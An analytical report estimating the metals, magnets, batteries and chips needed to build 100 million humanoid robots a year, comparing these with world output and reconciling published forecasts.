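# The Materials, Energy and Factories Needed to Build Hundreds of Millions of Robots

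## The fleet, the reference robot and the basic calculation

A general-purpose robot is a mobile robot with arms that can do many different physical tasks, such as loading a machine in the morning and stacking boxes in the afternoon. The best-known kind is the humanoid, which has a torso, two arms and usually two legs, so that it can work in rooms and with tools designed for people. Several companies already sell humanoids, mostly for research, education and entertainment. If such robots became able to do most physical work, buyers might want hundreds of millions of them, and each would take metal, a battery, chips, energy and a place on a factory line. Arithmetic is mostly enough to estimate how much of each the world would need, how that compares with present production, and how long it would take to build the robots. These estimates assume capable robots and willing buyers, and don't address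 whether or when either will exist.

Estimates of how many robots the world could build in a year vary widely. Benjamin Todd's January 2025 essay *How quickly could robots scale up?* compares the tonnage of the car industry with the weight of a robot and gives an order-of-magnitude estimate of about 1 billion. Frank Nikolic, an analyst at the commodity consultancy CRU, rated more than 830 US occupations by how easily a humanoid could take them over and judged 39% of them substitutable. Nikolic then extended the method to the rest of the world, assuming slower adoption in poorer countries. In the middle scenario, factories build 100 million humanoids in 2040 and 400 million in 2050. Ben Cleary, who manages a natural-resources fund at Tribeca Investment Partners, cites a lower Morgan Stanley forecast of 46 million sales in 2040.

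Actual production is far smaller than any of these figures. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Todd's figure of one billion is about 60,000 times that number.

The 2025 figure has decent support. Yicai's *机构：2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300%* (2026) reports that the market research firm Counterpoint expects shipments of more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026, up 210%, which implies about 16,000 in 2025. *Humanoid Robots and Lithium-ion Batteries* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) says only that 2025 shipments exceeded 10,000. The counts for 2026 disagree more. Counterpoint counted 22,000 in the first half and, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), more than 38,000 by the end of September. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid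 robot shipments in H1* (2026) cites the research firm IDC's count of over 19,000 for China in the first half, 77.9% of a world total that would be roughly 24,500. But *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) quotes the head of a Chinese industry body, who gave over 40,000 for China alone in the same six months. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a humanoid. The disagreement hardly matters here, since even the highest count, doubled to cover a full year, is less than a thousandth of 100 million.

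### Fleet and annual output

A fleet is the number of robots in working order at one time. Annual output is the number of robots that factories build in a year. The first is a stock and the second a flow, and a short example shows how they connect:

- Factories that build 100 million robots a year, with none wearing out, produce a fleet of 300 million in three years.
- If each robot lasts seven years, the average that Nikolic assumes, a fleet of 300 million needs about 43 million new robots a year just to stay the same size.

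Confusing the size of the fleet with annual output can make a result several times too high or too low. S&P Global (2026), for example, cites a finding that 10 billion humanoids in operation by 2040 would require another 16.5 million tonnes of copper. Most analysts estimate 6 or 7 kg of copper per humanoid, so a fleet that size would contain 60 to 70 million tonnes. The 16.5 million tonnes makes sense as annual demand if about 2.7 billion robots enter service each year. Likewise, Elon Musk's forecast of 10 billion robots by 2040 is for the fleet, while Todd's 1 billion is for a year's output, so factories working at Todd's rate would take ten years to build Musk's fleet.

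From here on, this report uses a reference fleet of 300 million working robots and a reference output of 100 million robots a year. That output equals Nikolic's figure for 2040, is close to the roughly 90 million cars the world builds each year by Todd's count, and is about 6,000 times the humanoid output of 2025. For the fleet, Cleary reports that Morgan Stanley expects 1 billion humanoids by 2050 and Bank of America 3 billion by 2060. *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots*, from Adamas Intelligence, a research firm that follows magnet and battery metals, is more cautious. It calls Musk's number "almost certainly impossible" by 2040 and forecasts production at less than 1% of that scale. The totals in this report are proportional to output, so a reader who prefers to assume 10 million robots a year can divide them by ten.

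### What one robot contains

The calculation also uses a reference robot, a 70 kg humanoid with 20 kg of aluminium, 20 kg of steel, 6 kg of copper, 3 kg of magnets, a battery that stores 2.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh), one main processor and 128 gigabytes of memory. No company sells exactly this robot. Some of the figures come from manufacturers' specifications, some come from analysts' estimates, and two are closer to guesses.

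Total mass is the easiest specification to check. Atlas is the heaviest of the well-known models, at 90 kg in Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026). Unitree, the Chinese manufacturer, lists its H2 PLUS at about 70 kg and its older H1 at 47 kg. Cleary's letter to investors gives 57 kg for the second generation of Tesla's Optimus. Sacra's *Figure AI* gives 61 kg for the Figure 03, made by the American company Figure. Figure's own announcement implies about 64 kg, because it describes the robot as 9% lighter than its predecessor, which weighed 70 kg according to Cleary's table.

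| Robot | Mass | Battery |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics Atlas | 90 kg | capacity not on the spec sheet; 4-hour run time |
| Unitree H2 PLUS | about 70 kg | 0.97 kWh |
| Figure 03 | 61 kg | 2.3 kWh |
| Tesla Optimus, second generation | 57 kg | 2.3 kWh |
| Unitree H1 | 47 kg | 0.86 kWh |

Analysts' estimates for a typical robot fall in the same range. Nikolic gives 50 to 90 kg, Adamas Intelligence an average of 60 kg, Cleary about 75 kg, and Todd 80 kg. So 70 kg is near the middle of the range for these designs, though it is well above the average weight of the robots now being made. Unitree shipped more than 7,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, reports that most were the G1, a small model of about 35 kg. Small robots suit classrooms and stage shows, but the reference robot is meant for work such as lifting crates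 all day, which requires stronger joints and a larger battery.

Aluminium forms most of the frame. Nikolic gives 17 to 25 kg per robot, and two Chinese organisations told Cleary's team that aluminium makes up about a third of a humanoid's weight, or 23 kg in a 70 kg machine. The reference robot has 20 kg, near the middle of Nikolic's range. Nikolic's world total of 10 million tonnes for 400 million robots works out at 25 kg each, so it is a quarter higher than the total for the same number of reference robots.

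According to Adamas Intelligence, a robot's copper is in the motor windings, the wiring and the battery, where thin copper foil collects the current. Nikolic estimates 4 to 8 kg per robot, Morgan Stanley's podcast *Humanoids’ Insatiable Hunger for Minerals* gives 6.5 kg, and Cleary thinks the content could reach 9 kg. The reference robot has 6 kg, including the battery foil. These sources are not fully independent, because Cleary takes several of the per-robot figures from Morgan Stanley. Cleary's fund also owns shares in copper and aluminium producers, so it stands to gain if investors expect high demand.

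Humanoid motors use neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB) magnets, the strongest kind in common use, which are about 30% rare-earth metals by weight. Estimates have to be converted before they can be compared, because some analysts count the whole magnet and others only the rare earths in it. Argus Media's *China's Lens to expand humanoid robot capacity* (2025) cites industry estimates of 3.5 to 4 kg of magnets per robot. Morgan Stanley's figure of about 1 kg of rare earths corresponds to a little over 3 kg of magnets, and Nikolic's 1 to 2 kg corresponds to between 3 and 7 kg. The reference robot's 3 kg is on the low side. The true amount depends heavily on the number of motors, which is still rising. Adamas Intelligence found an average of 36 in the humanoids built so far and expects the number to move towards 78, about the number of joints in a human body. Much of the increase would come from the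 hands. The H2 PLUS, for example, has 31 joint motors in its body, and its optional pair of hands adds 44 more powered movements.

The reference robot has a 2.5 kWh battery, slightly larger than the 2.3 kWh packs in the Optimus and the Figure 03, which are themselves large for walking robots today. Zhu and Wang report that two-legged humanoids generally carry less than 1 kWh, because the torso has little room, while humanoids on wheels usually carry more than 1.5 kWh. The reason for the large battery is run time, since even 2.3 kWh doesn't last an eight-hour shift. According to Zhu and Wang, the Optimus pack lasts only around two hours of active movement, whereas Figure, in *F.03 Battery Development*, advertises five hours at peak performance from a pack of the same size. The 2.5 kWh counts one pack per robot and no spares.

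Stating the battery's size in kilowatt-hours also avoids relying on published estimates of its metal content. Nikolic puts lithium, nickel and cobalt together at 4 to 8 kg per robot, and Morgan Stanley's separate figures for the three add up to 3.7 kg, of which 2 kg is lithium. That much lithium is hard to reconcile with a 2.5 kWh pack, which would contain about 0.25 kg at roughly 0.1 kg of lithium metal per kilowatt-hour. The analysts are probably counting lithium carbonate, the much heavier compound in which the metal trades.

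The memory line comes from a specification. Unitree's H2 PLUS uses Nvidia's Jetson T5000, a robot computer with 128 gigabytes of LPDDR, the low-power memory also found in phones. Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Robot Supply Chain* claims that the same family of computers runs more than 80% of humanoids in development. The processor's size, 400 square millimetres of silicon (a square 2 cm on a side), is an assumption. The reference robot leaves out smaller chips, including the 30 to 40 microcontrollers that Humanoid.guide says each humanoid carries for its joints and sensors.

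The steel estimate is the least well supported, because Nikolic gives no figure for steel and groups it with plastics and "other components" as the remaining weight. The named metals total about 35 kg at the midpoints of Nikolic's ranges, so the makeup of the other 35 kg of a 70 kg robot is largely unknown.

Two further sources imply different amounts of steel. The research firm IDTechEx, whose findings Industry Europe published, attributes 56% of a humanoid's weight to its actuators, the units of motor and gearing that move the joints, and names steel as their main metal. A 70 kg robot would therefore have 39 kg of actuators, or 32 kg after subtracting 3 kg of magnets and perhaps 4 kg of copper windings. If more than half of that is steel, the robot contains at least 16 kg of it. Humanoid.guide, however, assigns 56% of the mass to aluminium alloys and PEEK, a tough engineering plastic. Subtracting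 those, the copper, the magnets and a battery of perhaps 12 kg leaves only about 10 kg for steel and everything else. The reference robot's 20 kg of steel follows IDTechEx, mainly because gears, bearings and screws have to be hard and are normally steel, but the true figure could easily be half that.

### The demand-share formula

With a robot and an output fixed, one formula serves for every input:

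demand share = robots per year × amount per robot × scrap allowance ÷ world annual output

The demand share is the amount of an input the robots need each year divided by the world's current annual production of it. For example, suppose the world produces 10 million tonnes of a hypothetical metal a year. If each robot contains 2 kg and the scrap allowance is 1.25, then 100 million robots a year need 250,000 tonnes, and the demand share is 2.5%. At this reference output, each kilogram of a material in the robot adds 100,000 tonnes to annual demand, before the scrap allowance.

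The scrap allowance covers material that the manufacturer buys and then cuts away. If a workshop mills a 1 kg aluminium knee-joint housing from a 2.5 kg block, the scrap allowance for that part is 2.5. The shavings are remelted, so most of the metal is not lost, but a smelter or remelting plant still had to supply the whole block. Casting and stamping waste much less because they form the part close to its final shape. Figure switched from machining to die casting, stamping and moulding for the Figure 03 battery in order to supply a line with a capacity of 12,000 robots a year. A factory system building 100 million would have every reason to go further, so the high allowances of today's small workshops are a poor guide to mass production. For batteries and chips, the same factor covers cells and processors that fail their tests.

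For parts counted in units, it often helps to reverse the calculation and find the component ceiling, which is the number of robots that could be built each year if they used all of the part's current world output. If the world makes 50 million of some gear a year and each robot needs ten, the ceiling is 5 million robots a year. At an output of 100 million robots a year, the demand share is 2,000%. Denain and Rivière use ceilings of this kind and add that real limits are lower, because other buyers would still be buying the part.

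Those other buyers are one reason why even a small share can be hard to supply. S&P Global lists electric vehicles, wind turbines, consumer electronics and defence contractors as competitors for the same magnets, and expects a copper shortage even if no robots are built. A new buyer who wants 3% of a market with no spare supply has to outbid someone or wait for new supply. Mines that opened between 2020 and 2024 took an average of 17.9 years to reach production. The formula also treats all steel as one material and all magnets as another. Robot makers need particular grades, such as magnets that keep their strength in a hot motor, and a small share of all magnets may be a large share of the supply of those grades.

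A large share can be easy to supply for the opposite reasons. An industry with spare capacity can meet new demand by restarting idle lines, without taking supply from other buyers. Lithium was in roughly that position in 2025, when the market was so oversupplied that Cleary thought even demand from robots would not balance it soon. S&P Global likewise describes lithium and nickel as abundant, with falling prices. World output of some inputs is also low only because demand has been low, and a factory that makes them may take a year or two to build, while a mine takes nearly two decades. A demand share therefore indicates how much an industry would have to increase output, but how quickly it could do so depends on the industry.

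The table gives the reference robot's contents and the yearly totals for 100 million robots. The totals count only what ends up in finished robots, with a scrap allowance of 1.

| Input | Per robot | Per year at reference output | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 20 kg | 2 million tonnes | analysts' estimates, in fair agreement |
| Steel | 20 kg | 2 million tonnes | assumed; could be half |
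| Copper, battery foil included | 6 kg | 600,000 tonnes | analysts' estimates, in fair agreement |
| NdFeB magnets | 3 kg | 300,000 tonnes, of which about 90,000 tonnes rare earths | low side of analysts' estimates |
| Rest of battery, plastics, electronics and other parts | 21 kg | 2.1 million tonnes | remainder |
| Whole robot | 70 kg | 7 million tonnes | makers' specifications |
| Battery capacity | 2.5 kWh | 250 million kWh (250 GWh) | slightly above the largest packs in the table of current robots |
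| Main processor | one, 400 mm² | 100 million chips, 40,000 m² of silicon | size assumed |
| Memory | 128 GB | 12.8 billion GB | maker's specification |

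## Steel, aluminium and copper

Steel, aluminium and copper account for 46 kg of the 70 kg reference robot. Building 100 million robots a year would take only a small part of the world's output of each metal. A billion a year would be harder to supply, especially with copper, because new copper mines take so long to open.

Steel is the easiest of the three to supply. The World Steel Association's *World Steel in Figures 2026* puts world output of crude steel, the metal as it first solidifies, at 1,849 million tonnes in 2025. The robots' 2 million tonnes is about 0.1% of that. The evidence for 20 kg of steel per humanoid is weak, but doubling that figure would still leave the share far below 1%. The industry also has spare capacity. Output in 2025 was 38 million tonnes lower than in 2024, a drop 19 times as large as what the robots need, and S&P Global reports a further fall of 0.7% in the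 first half of 2026. India alone added 41.4 million tonnes of steelmaking capacity between 2021 and 2025, according to the OECD's *Global steelmaking capacity reaches new highs*.

Mysteel's *IAI* (2026) reports that smelters produced 73.78 million tonnes of primary aluminium (metal made from ore) in 2025, by the International Aluminium Institute's count. The robots' 2 million tonnes would be 2.7% of that, or about ten days of production. The total excludes remelted scrap, so the robots' share of all aluminium would be lower.

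World copper production can be measured at the mine or at the refinery, and analysts don't always specify which they are using. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, the US Geological Survey's yearly summary, estimates that mines produced 23 million tonnes in 2025 and refineries 29 million, mainly because refineries also process scrap. Wire makers buy refined copper, so refinery output is the better comparison. The robots' 600,000 tonnes is 2.1% of it, or 2.6% of mine output. The International Copper Study Group, an intergovernmental body that tracks the market, forecast in October 2025 that refined copper use would reach a similar total, 28.7 million tonnes, in 2026 (Reuters, carried by KRRO).

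| Metal | World output in 2025 | 100 million robots a year | One billion robots a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude steel | 1,849 million tonnes | 2 million tonnes (0.1%) | 20 million tonnes (1.1%) |
| Primary aluminium | 73.8 million tonnes | 2 million tonnes (2.7%) | 20 million tonnes (27%) |
| Refined copper | 29 million tonnes | 0.6 million tonnes (2.1%) | 6 million tonnes (21%) |

These figures leave out the scrap allowance, which matters most for aluminium. If robot makers milled every aluminium part from solid block, with an allowance of 2.5, they would need to buy 5 million tonnes a year for 100 million robots and 50 million tonnes for a billion. Because 50 million tonnes is two-thirds of a year's primary aluminium output, makers on that scale would have to cast their frames.

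### Robots and cars

A typical car contains roughly 900 kg of steel and 200 kg of aluminium, though both amounts vary with the size of the car and the region. Better figures exist for copper. *Copper in the Age of AI* (Yergin, Pascual and colleagues, S&P Global, January 2026) gives 25 kg for a petrol car and 2.9 times as much, about 73 kg, for an electric one. It puts the copper in all vehicles sold in 2025 at 4 million tonnes. Spread over about 90 million cars, that is 44 kg each, which is probably a little high for cars alone because the total seems to include lorries and buses.

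| Metal | Typical car | Reference robot | Robots per car | Yearly use in cars | Share of that for 100 million robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 900 kg | 20 kg | 45 | 81 million tonnes | 2.5% |
| Aluminium | 200 kg | 20 kg | 10 | 18 million tonnes | 11% |
| Copper | 44 kg (petrol 25, electric 73) | 6 kg | 7 (petrol 4, electric 12) | 4 million tonnes | 15% |

Robots contain far more copper for their weight than cars do, because a robot is mostly motors, gears and wiring, while a car is mostly a steel shell. This affects estimates, such as Todd's, that compare the two industries by tonnage. If all the metal now used to build cars went to robots instead, there would be enough steel for about 4 billion robots a year and enough aluminium for 900 million, but only enough copper for about 670 million. Todd's figure of a billion is the right order of magnitude, but somewhat too high given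 the copper available.

### Reconciling the published totals

Nikolic estimates that 400 million robots a year would need about 10 million tonnes of aluminium and 2.4 million tonnes of copper. Those totals equal 14% of primary aluminium output and 8% of refined copper output in 2025. The copper total is based on 6 kg per robot, the middle of Nikolic's range, but the aluminium total is based on 25 kg, the top of its range. Using the middle of the aluminium range would give 8.4 million tonnes.

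Yergin and colleagues write that a fleet of one billion humanoids in 2040 would need about 1.6 million tonnes of copper "annually". According to a note under the study's chart, this is the copper for robots built in the single year 2040, at the end of a ten-year build-up. The same page gives 4 to 8 kg of copper per robot, so that amount is enough for 200 to 400 million robots, or about 270 million at 6 kg each. At 6 kg each, the whole fleet would contain about 6 million tonnes. The press release, S&P Global's *'Substantial Shortfall' in Copper Supply Widens as the Race for AI* (2026), repeats the sentence without the note, and S&P Global's later news report on a fleet of 10 billion omits both the note and the word "annually".

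Adamas Intelligence calculates that a fleet of 10 billion robots would take four times the world's annual copper production. The firm doesn't publish the copper content per robot, but its total implies about 9 kg if "production" means mine output and 11 kg if it means refined copper. The firm also assumes that factories would build nearly 5 billion of these robots in 2040 alone. That year's robots would need about twice the copper the world now produces annually, so total capacity would have to triple if other buyers kept using as much copper as they do now. The firm describes this as a "2-fold increase" in copper capacity for robots, which could be misread as a doubling of present capacity.

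For the same fleet of 10 billion robots, Adamas Intelligence implies about 46 million tonnes of copper in 2040, while the S&P Global study implies 16.5 million. The first figure is about 2.8 times the second because Adamas Intelligence assumes that about 1.8 times as many robots are built in the final year and that each contains about 1.5 times as much copper.

| Estimate | Robots built in the year | Copper per robot | Copper in the year | Share of 2025 refined output |
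|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference output | 100 million | 6 kg | 0.6 million tonnes | 2% |
| Yergin and colleagues, fleet of 1 billion | about 270 million | 6 kg (middle of range) | 1.6 million tonnes | 6% |
| Nikolic, 2050 | 400 million | 6 kg | 2.4 million tonnes | 8% |
| Yergin and colleagues, fleet of 10 billion | about 2.75 billion | 6 kg (middle of range) | 16.5 million tonnes | 57% |
| Adamas Intelligence, fleet of 10 billion | nearly 5 billion | about 9 kg | about 46 million tonnes | about 160% |

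The estimates disagree mostly about how many robots people will build each year. Their figures for the copper in one robot differ by less than a factor of two.

### How fast supply can grow

Even a 2% share of the copper market could be hard to secure, because other buyers already expect to use any growth in supply.

Yergin and colleagues project that copper demand will rise from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040, as the world builds power lines, electric cars and data centres. Over the same period, they expect mine output to fall from 23 to 22 million tonnes as old mines decline, and recycled copper to rise from 4 to 10 million. That leaves a shortfall of 10 million tonnes in 2040. The demand projection does not include robots. The reference output of robots would increase the shortfall to 10.6 million tonnes, and a billion robots a year would increase it to 16 million.

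The forecast deserves some caution. Mining companies and metal traders, including BHP, Rio Tinto, Freeport-McMoRan and Trafigura, supported the study, and its proposed remedies include faster mining permits. S&P Global takes sole responsibility for the conclusions. The study is also unclear about what the 22 million tonnes includes. One passage describes it as output without any new mines or expansions, but according to the chart notes it includes planned projects, discounted for the chance that they never open. If the first description is right, the gap is much easier to close.

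New mines take a long time to open in either case. At the recent average of 17.9 years from discovery to production, a deposit found today would yield its first copper in late 2044. The wait is shorter for deposits already found, and the average includes years when owners held deposits until the price justified mining them. Expanding existing mines, which already have roads, power and processing plants, would provide 48% of the new supply in the study's list of projects. But the ore is getting poorer. South American mines got 1.3 tonnes of copper from every 100 tonnes of ore in 2000 and get 0.7 tonnes now, so they have to dig and crush nearly twice as much rock for the same amount of copper.

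In April 2026 the International Copper Study Group forecast that mine output would grow by 1.6% in 2026 and 2.3% in 2027, according to JM Financial Services' *World world refined copper production to rise by 0.4% in 2026* (2026). That is growth of roughly 370,000 tonnes in 2026 and 540,000 in 2027. If robot output climbed evenly from almost nothing to 100 million a year over ten years, robots would add 60,000 tonnes to copper demand each year, between a ninth and a sixth of the forecast growth in mine output. If robot output climbed to one billion a year instead, robots would add 600,000 tonnes each year, more than the forecast growth in either year.

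There is no shortage of refined copper right now. Reuters' *Global refined copper market to swing to surplus in 2026, group says* (2026) gives the International Copper Study Group's April forecast of a surplus of 96,000 tonnes in 2026 and 377,000 tonnes in 2027. The 2027 surplus would be enough for about 63 million robots. Canadian Mining Journal's *Global copper surplus to more than triple by 2027* (2026) reports that in October the group still expected the surplus to more than triple by 2027. But the growth comes from new smelters, which need ore or scrap from elsewhere.

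Aluminium has a milder version of the same problem. For most of the past two decades, nearly all the industry's growth was in China, where the government caps output at 45 million tonnes a year. Chinese smelters made 44.2 million tonnes in 2025, which leaves 0.8 million tonnes under the cap, enough for only 40 million robots. The head of the International Aluminium Institute told S&P Global that further growth will rely on India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. New smelters there would need a lot of electricity, but they wouldn't require new mine discoveries on the scale that copper does.

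In 2026, a disruption to a few per cent of the world's aluminium supply tightened the market and raised prices. Gulf smelters, which make roughly 6 million tonnes in a normal year, were running at 62% of their prewar rate in April, according to S&P Global. Over a full year, that loss would be a little over 2 million tonnes, about what 100 million robots would use. Robot demand would build up over years and give smelters time to respond, so its effect should be gentler.

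### Price, scrap and substitutes

A forecast copper shortfall implies higher prices, because buyers can't use copper that nobody has produced. Higher prices would hurt robot makers less than most other buyers. *RANKED (2026)*, Mining.com's list of the largest copper mines, reports a record price of $14,500 a tonne in January 2026. At that price, the copper in the reference robot costs $87. Doubling the price would add $87 to the cost of the robot, less than half a per cent of the $20,000 that Nikolic assumes for a humanoid, and over $1,000 to the cost of making an electric car. Carmakers, builders and appliance makers would therefore look for savings well before robot makers did.

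High prices have been slow to increase supply, however. The price of copper rose 40% in 2025, but in November 2026 Chile's copper commission cut its production forecasts while raising its 2027 price forecast by 17% (Canadian Mining Journal, *Chile copper outlook worsens as price forecast rises*, 2026). One reason for weak supply this year is that war in the Middle East and a Chinese export ban have disrupted trade in sulphuric acid, which producers need for about a fifth of the world's copper (Els, *Acid test*, 2026). Some analysts are more hopeful about the longer run. Nick Trickett of S&P Global expects the money now available, along with government support, to produce a stronger response from miners.

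More recycling may do little to narrow the projected 10-million-tonne copper gap. Recyclers recover only about half the copper in discarded products, but the projection already assumes that recycling more than doubles. By 2040, it would provide 10 of the 32 million tonnes supplied, close to the one-third that Yergin and colleagues consider the most that even very aggressive efforts could achieve.

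Aluminium can replace some copper. It conducts only 60% as well, so an aluminium wire has to be thicker, but it still weighs half as much as the copper wire it replaces. Replacing 600,000 tonnes of copper would take about 300,000 tonnes of aluminium, or 0.4% of world output. Most of the savings would come from the uses that Flanagan lists, such as power cable, car radiators and refrigeration tube, rather than from robots, whose joint motors have little room for thicker windings. Yergin and colleagues object that industry has already made most of the feasible switches, but the remaining ones wouldn't have to be large. Construction uses 7.5 million tonnes of copper a year, and cutting that by 8% would free enough for 100 million robots.

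Some copper will also become available without any effort to save it, as sales of petrol cars fall. Yergin and colleagues expect these sales to drop from 50 million in 2025 to 22 million in 2040, which would free 700,000 tonnes of copper a year, slightly more than the reference output needs. But demand from electric cars will grow by 3.7 million tonnes over the same years. Robot makers would have to outbid electric carmakers for the copper, and they probably could, because each robot needs only $87 of it.

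Adamas Intelligence considers the more speculative possibility that robots could raise supply by working in mines, but expects the gain to be small compared with the needs of 10 billion robots. Extra labour would also do little to shorten the years that mining companies spend on permits, environmental reviews and consultation with local communities.

Higher prices and modest cuts in other buyers' copper use seem enough to supply 100 million robots a year, even if miners respond slowly. But a billion robots a year would require 6 million tonnes, equal to 80% of all the copper used in construction, and no plausible amount of substitution would free that much. The world would have to open many new mines, and their lead times would limit how fast robot production could grow.

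### Reserves and depletion

Slow growth in yearly copper supply doesn't mean the world is running out of copper. Flanagan puts world copper reserves, the deposits that companies could mine profitably today, at 980 million tonnes. Identified resources, which also include known deposits not yet worth mining, total 1.5 billion tonnes, and geologists estimate that undiscovered deposits hold another 3.5 billion.

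The reference fleet of 300 million robots would contain 1.8 million tonnes of copper, which is about 0.2% of reserves and less than a month of mining at the present rate. Ten billion robots would contain 60 million tonnes, or 6% of reserves. The higher copper content that Adamas Intelligence implies would raise that share to 9%.

Copper reserves equal about 43 years of mine output, but the supply could last longer because reserves grow when prices rise, methods improve or companies drill around their existing mines. Yergin and colleagues count 400 million tonnes added to reserves and resources since 2005. Recyclers can also recover the copper from retired robots. Iron and aluminium are far more abundant in the earth's crust than copper, so depletion is even less of a concern for them.

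### Grades of metal

Some of the grades that robot makers need come from much smaller industries than the totals for steel and aluminium suggest. Motor cores, for example, are stacks of thin electrical steel, an alloy of iron and silicon that wastes little energy when the magnetic field reverses. If each robot's cores contain 4 kg of this steel, building 100 million robots a year takes 400,000 tonnes, or about 0.02% of the 1,849 million tonne total for steel. But if mills produced 2 million tonnes of a suitable thin grade, the demand share would be 20%, and makers of electric cars want the same sheet. Stamping round cores out of flat sheet also leaves a lot of offcuts, so the scrap allowance is well above 1.

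Bearings and gears need hard steel with very few impurities, because a speck of oxide can start a crack under repeated load. Relatively few mills specialise in this steel. Two of the best-known producers, Sanyo Special Steel and Ovako, belong to Nippon Steel, and the World Steel Association includes their output in that company's 58 million tonnes. Adding capacity means building new furnaces, rolling lines and heat-treatment plants, then convincing customers that the steel is clean enough. This can take several years, though far less time than developing a copper mine.

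The narrower grade may make aluminium easier to supply. Die-cast frames use alloys with added silicon, which flow easily into a mould, and foundries make much of this metal from remelted scrap. Cast robot frames would therefore need less metal from primary smelters than the 2.7% suggests. Petrol engines now use a lot of cast aluminium, so as sales of petrol cars fall, foundries should have spare metal and idle machines. Joints that carry heavy loads may still need stronger alloys, which makers forge or mill from new metal.

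## Magnets, gears and other precision parts

The amount of metal in a part is a poor guide to how hard it would be to supply. Gears and screws are mostly steel, and 100 million robots would need only about 0.1% of world steel output, but factories would have to make about 200 times as many of certain gearboxes as they do now. 100 million robots would also need roughly as many magnets as the world produces today, although magnets make up only 3 kg of the 70 kg reference robot.

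### World magnet output

An electric motor turns because its magnets push against copper coils that carry a current. Stronger magnets give a motor of the same size more torque, or turning force. That matters especially in a robot, because the shoulder has to lift the motors in the elbow and wrist as well as the load. According to IDTechEx, over 95% of the motors in humanoids contain rare-earth magnets.

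Building 100 million robots a year would take 300,000 tonnes of NdFeB magnets, at 3 kg of magnets per robot. Estimates of world output vary by about 40%. MarketPublishers' *Global Nd-Fe-B Magnet Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032*, a commercial market survey, gives sales of 315,000 tonnes in 2025. The Oregon Group, which publishes research on critical minerals, cites an Adamas Intelligence forecast that demand will nearly quadruple between 2024 and 2040, to more than 880,000 tonnes, which implies about 220,000 to 240,000 tonnes in 2024.

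Demand for the rare earths in the magnets provides a separate check. *Rare Earth Elements*, a 2026 study by the International Energy Agency, projects that demand for the four magnet rare earths will rise by a third between 2024 and 2030, to more than 120,000 tonnes. Demand in 2024 was therefore about 90,000 tonnes, including small amounts for ceramics, displays and other uses.

| Measure of world supply | Amount per year | Share for 100 million robots |
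|---|---|---|
| NdFeB magnets, 2025 (MarketPublishers) | 315,000 tonnes | 95% |
| NdFeB magnets, 2024 (implied by Adamas Intelligence) | 220,000–240,000 tonnes | 125–136% |
| Magnet rare earths, 2024 (implied by the IEA) | about 90,000 tonnes | about 100% |

The demand share is therefore about 100%, compared with 2% for copper. A robot needs about as much magnet material as an electric car, whose drive motor contains 2 to 4 kg according to the IEA. About 17 million electric cars were sold in 2024, so 100 million robots would need nearly six times as much magnet material as those cars.

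### Checking the weight per robot

Adamas Intelligence calculates that 10 billion robots would take 186 times the world's annual output of NdFeB magnets. The firm doesn't publish the weight of magnets it assumes per robot, but multiplying the 2024 world output its figures imply by 186 gives 41 to 45 million tonnes, or 4.1 to 4.5 kg per robot. Roughly 1.3 kg of that, or about 30%, would be rare earths, which is within the 1 to 2 kg that Nikolic gives in *The next commodity battleground*.

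In February 2026 the firm's managing director, Ryan Castilloux, told S&P Global that 10 billion robots would need "more than 100 times" current magnet production. He may have been loosely restating the earlier figure of 186 times, or using a new calculation that assumes higher world output or lighter magnets. At the reference robot's 3 kg of magnets each, 10 billion robots would need 95 times the 2025 production figure from MarketPublishers, or about 130 times the 2024 figure from Adamas Intelligence.

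These multiples would be lower for a smaller fleet. The reference fleet of 300 million robots would contain 900,000 tonnes of magnets, or three to four years of present output.

### How fast magnet output can grow

The magnet industry would have to roughly double to supply 100 million robots a year while still serving its other buyers. It has already doubled once since 2015, measured by demand for magnet rare earths. Adamas Intelligence's forecast of demand in 2040 is 580,000 tonnes more than 100 million reference robots would need. However, this is a forecast of demand rather than supply, and some of that demand comes from robots. In *Rare earths*, the firm expects annual humanoid production to reach tens of millions by 2040 and robotics to become the largest user of NdFeB magnets.

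After the ore is mined, refiners separate the rare earths from one another in dozens or even hundreds of chemical stages, because the elements behave almost alike, and then turn the oxides into metal. Magnet makers mill an alloy of that metal into powder, press it, heat it until the grains fuse, and then machine, coat and magnetise the result. Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* describes a new magnet plant in Inner Mongolia with a capacity of 5,000 tonnes a year. Producing the reference output would take 60 plants of that size, plus the refineries to supply them.

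Most of this industry is in China, which made 94% of the world's sintered magnets (the strong kind, made from fused powder) in 2024. According to the IEA, projects announced elsewhere could make metals, alloys and magnets containing about 18,000 tonnes of rare earths a year by 2035. Even if robot makers took all of that, it would be enough for only 20 million robots a year. Few companies outside China supply the presses, furnaces and separation equipment these projects need, and the IEA warns that delivery can take several years.

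Rare earths also come out of the ground together. The magnet elements make up about half the tonnage that the industry sells, and most of the rest is cerium and lanthanum, which are cheap and already plentiful. Producing another 90,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths would also produce a similar amount of these other metals, which mines would have to sell or treat as waste. Even counting the unwanted metals, the rare earths mined for the reference fleet would come to less than 1% of the 90 million tonnes of oxides in known reserves.

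Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. The IEA estimates that meeting demand outside China with mines, refineries and magnet plants that are also outside China would cost about $60 billion over ten years. Scaling that up to 90,000 tonnes of rare earths a year gives very roughly $120 to 200 billion. At Nikolic's price of $20,000 per robot, 100 million robots a year would sell for $2 trillion.

As with copper, robot makers could outbid many other users for rare earths. Rare-earth oxide for magnets cost about $120 a kilogram in February 2026, twice its price the previous July. (S&P Global quotes an adviser who said $120,000 a kilogram but must have meant a tonne.) The reference robot needs about 1 kg of oxide, so another doubling would add only about $120 to its cost.

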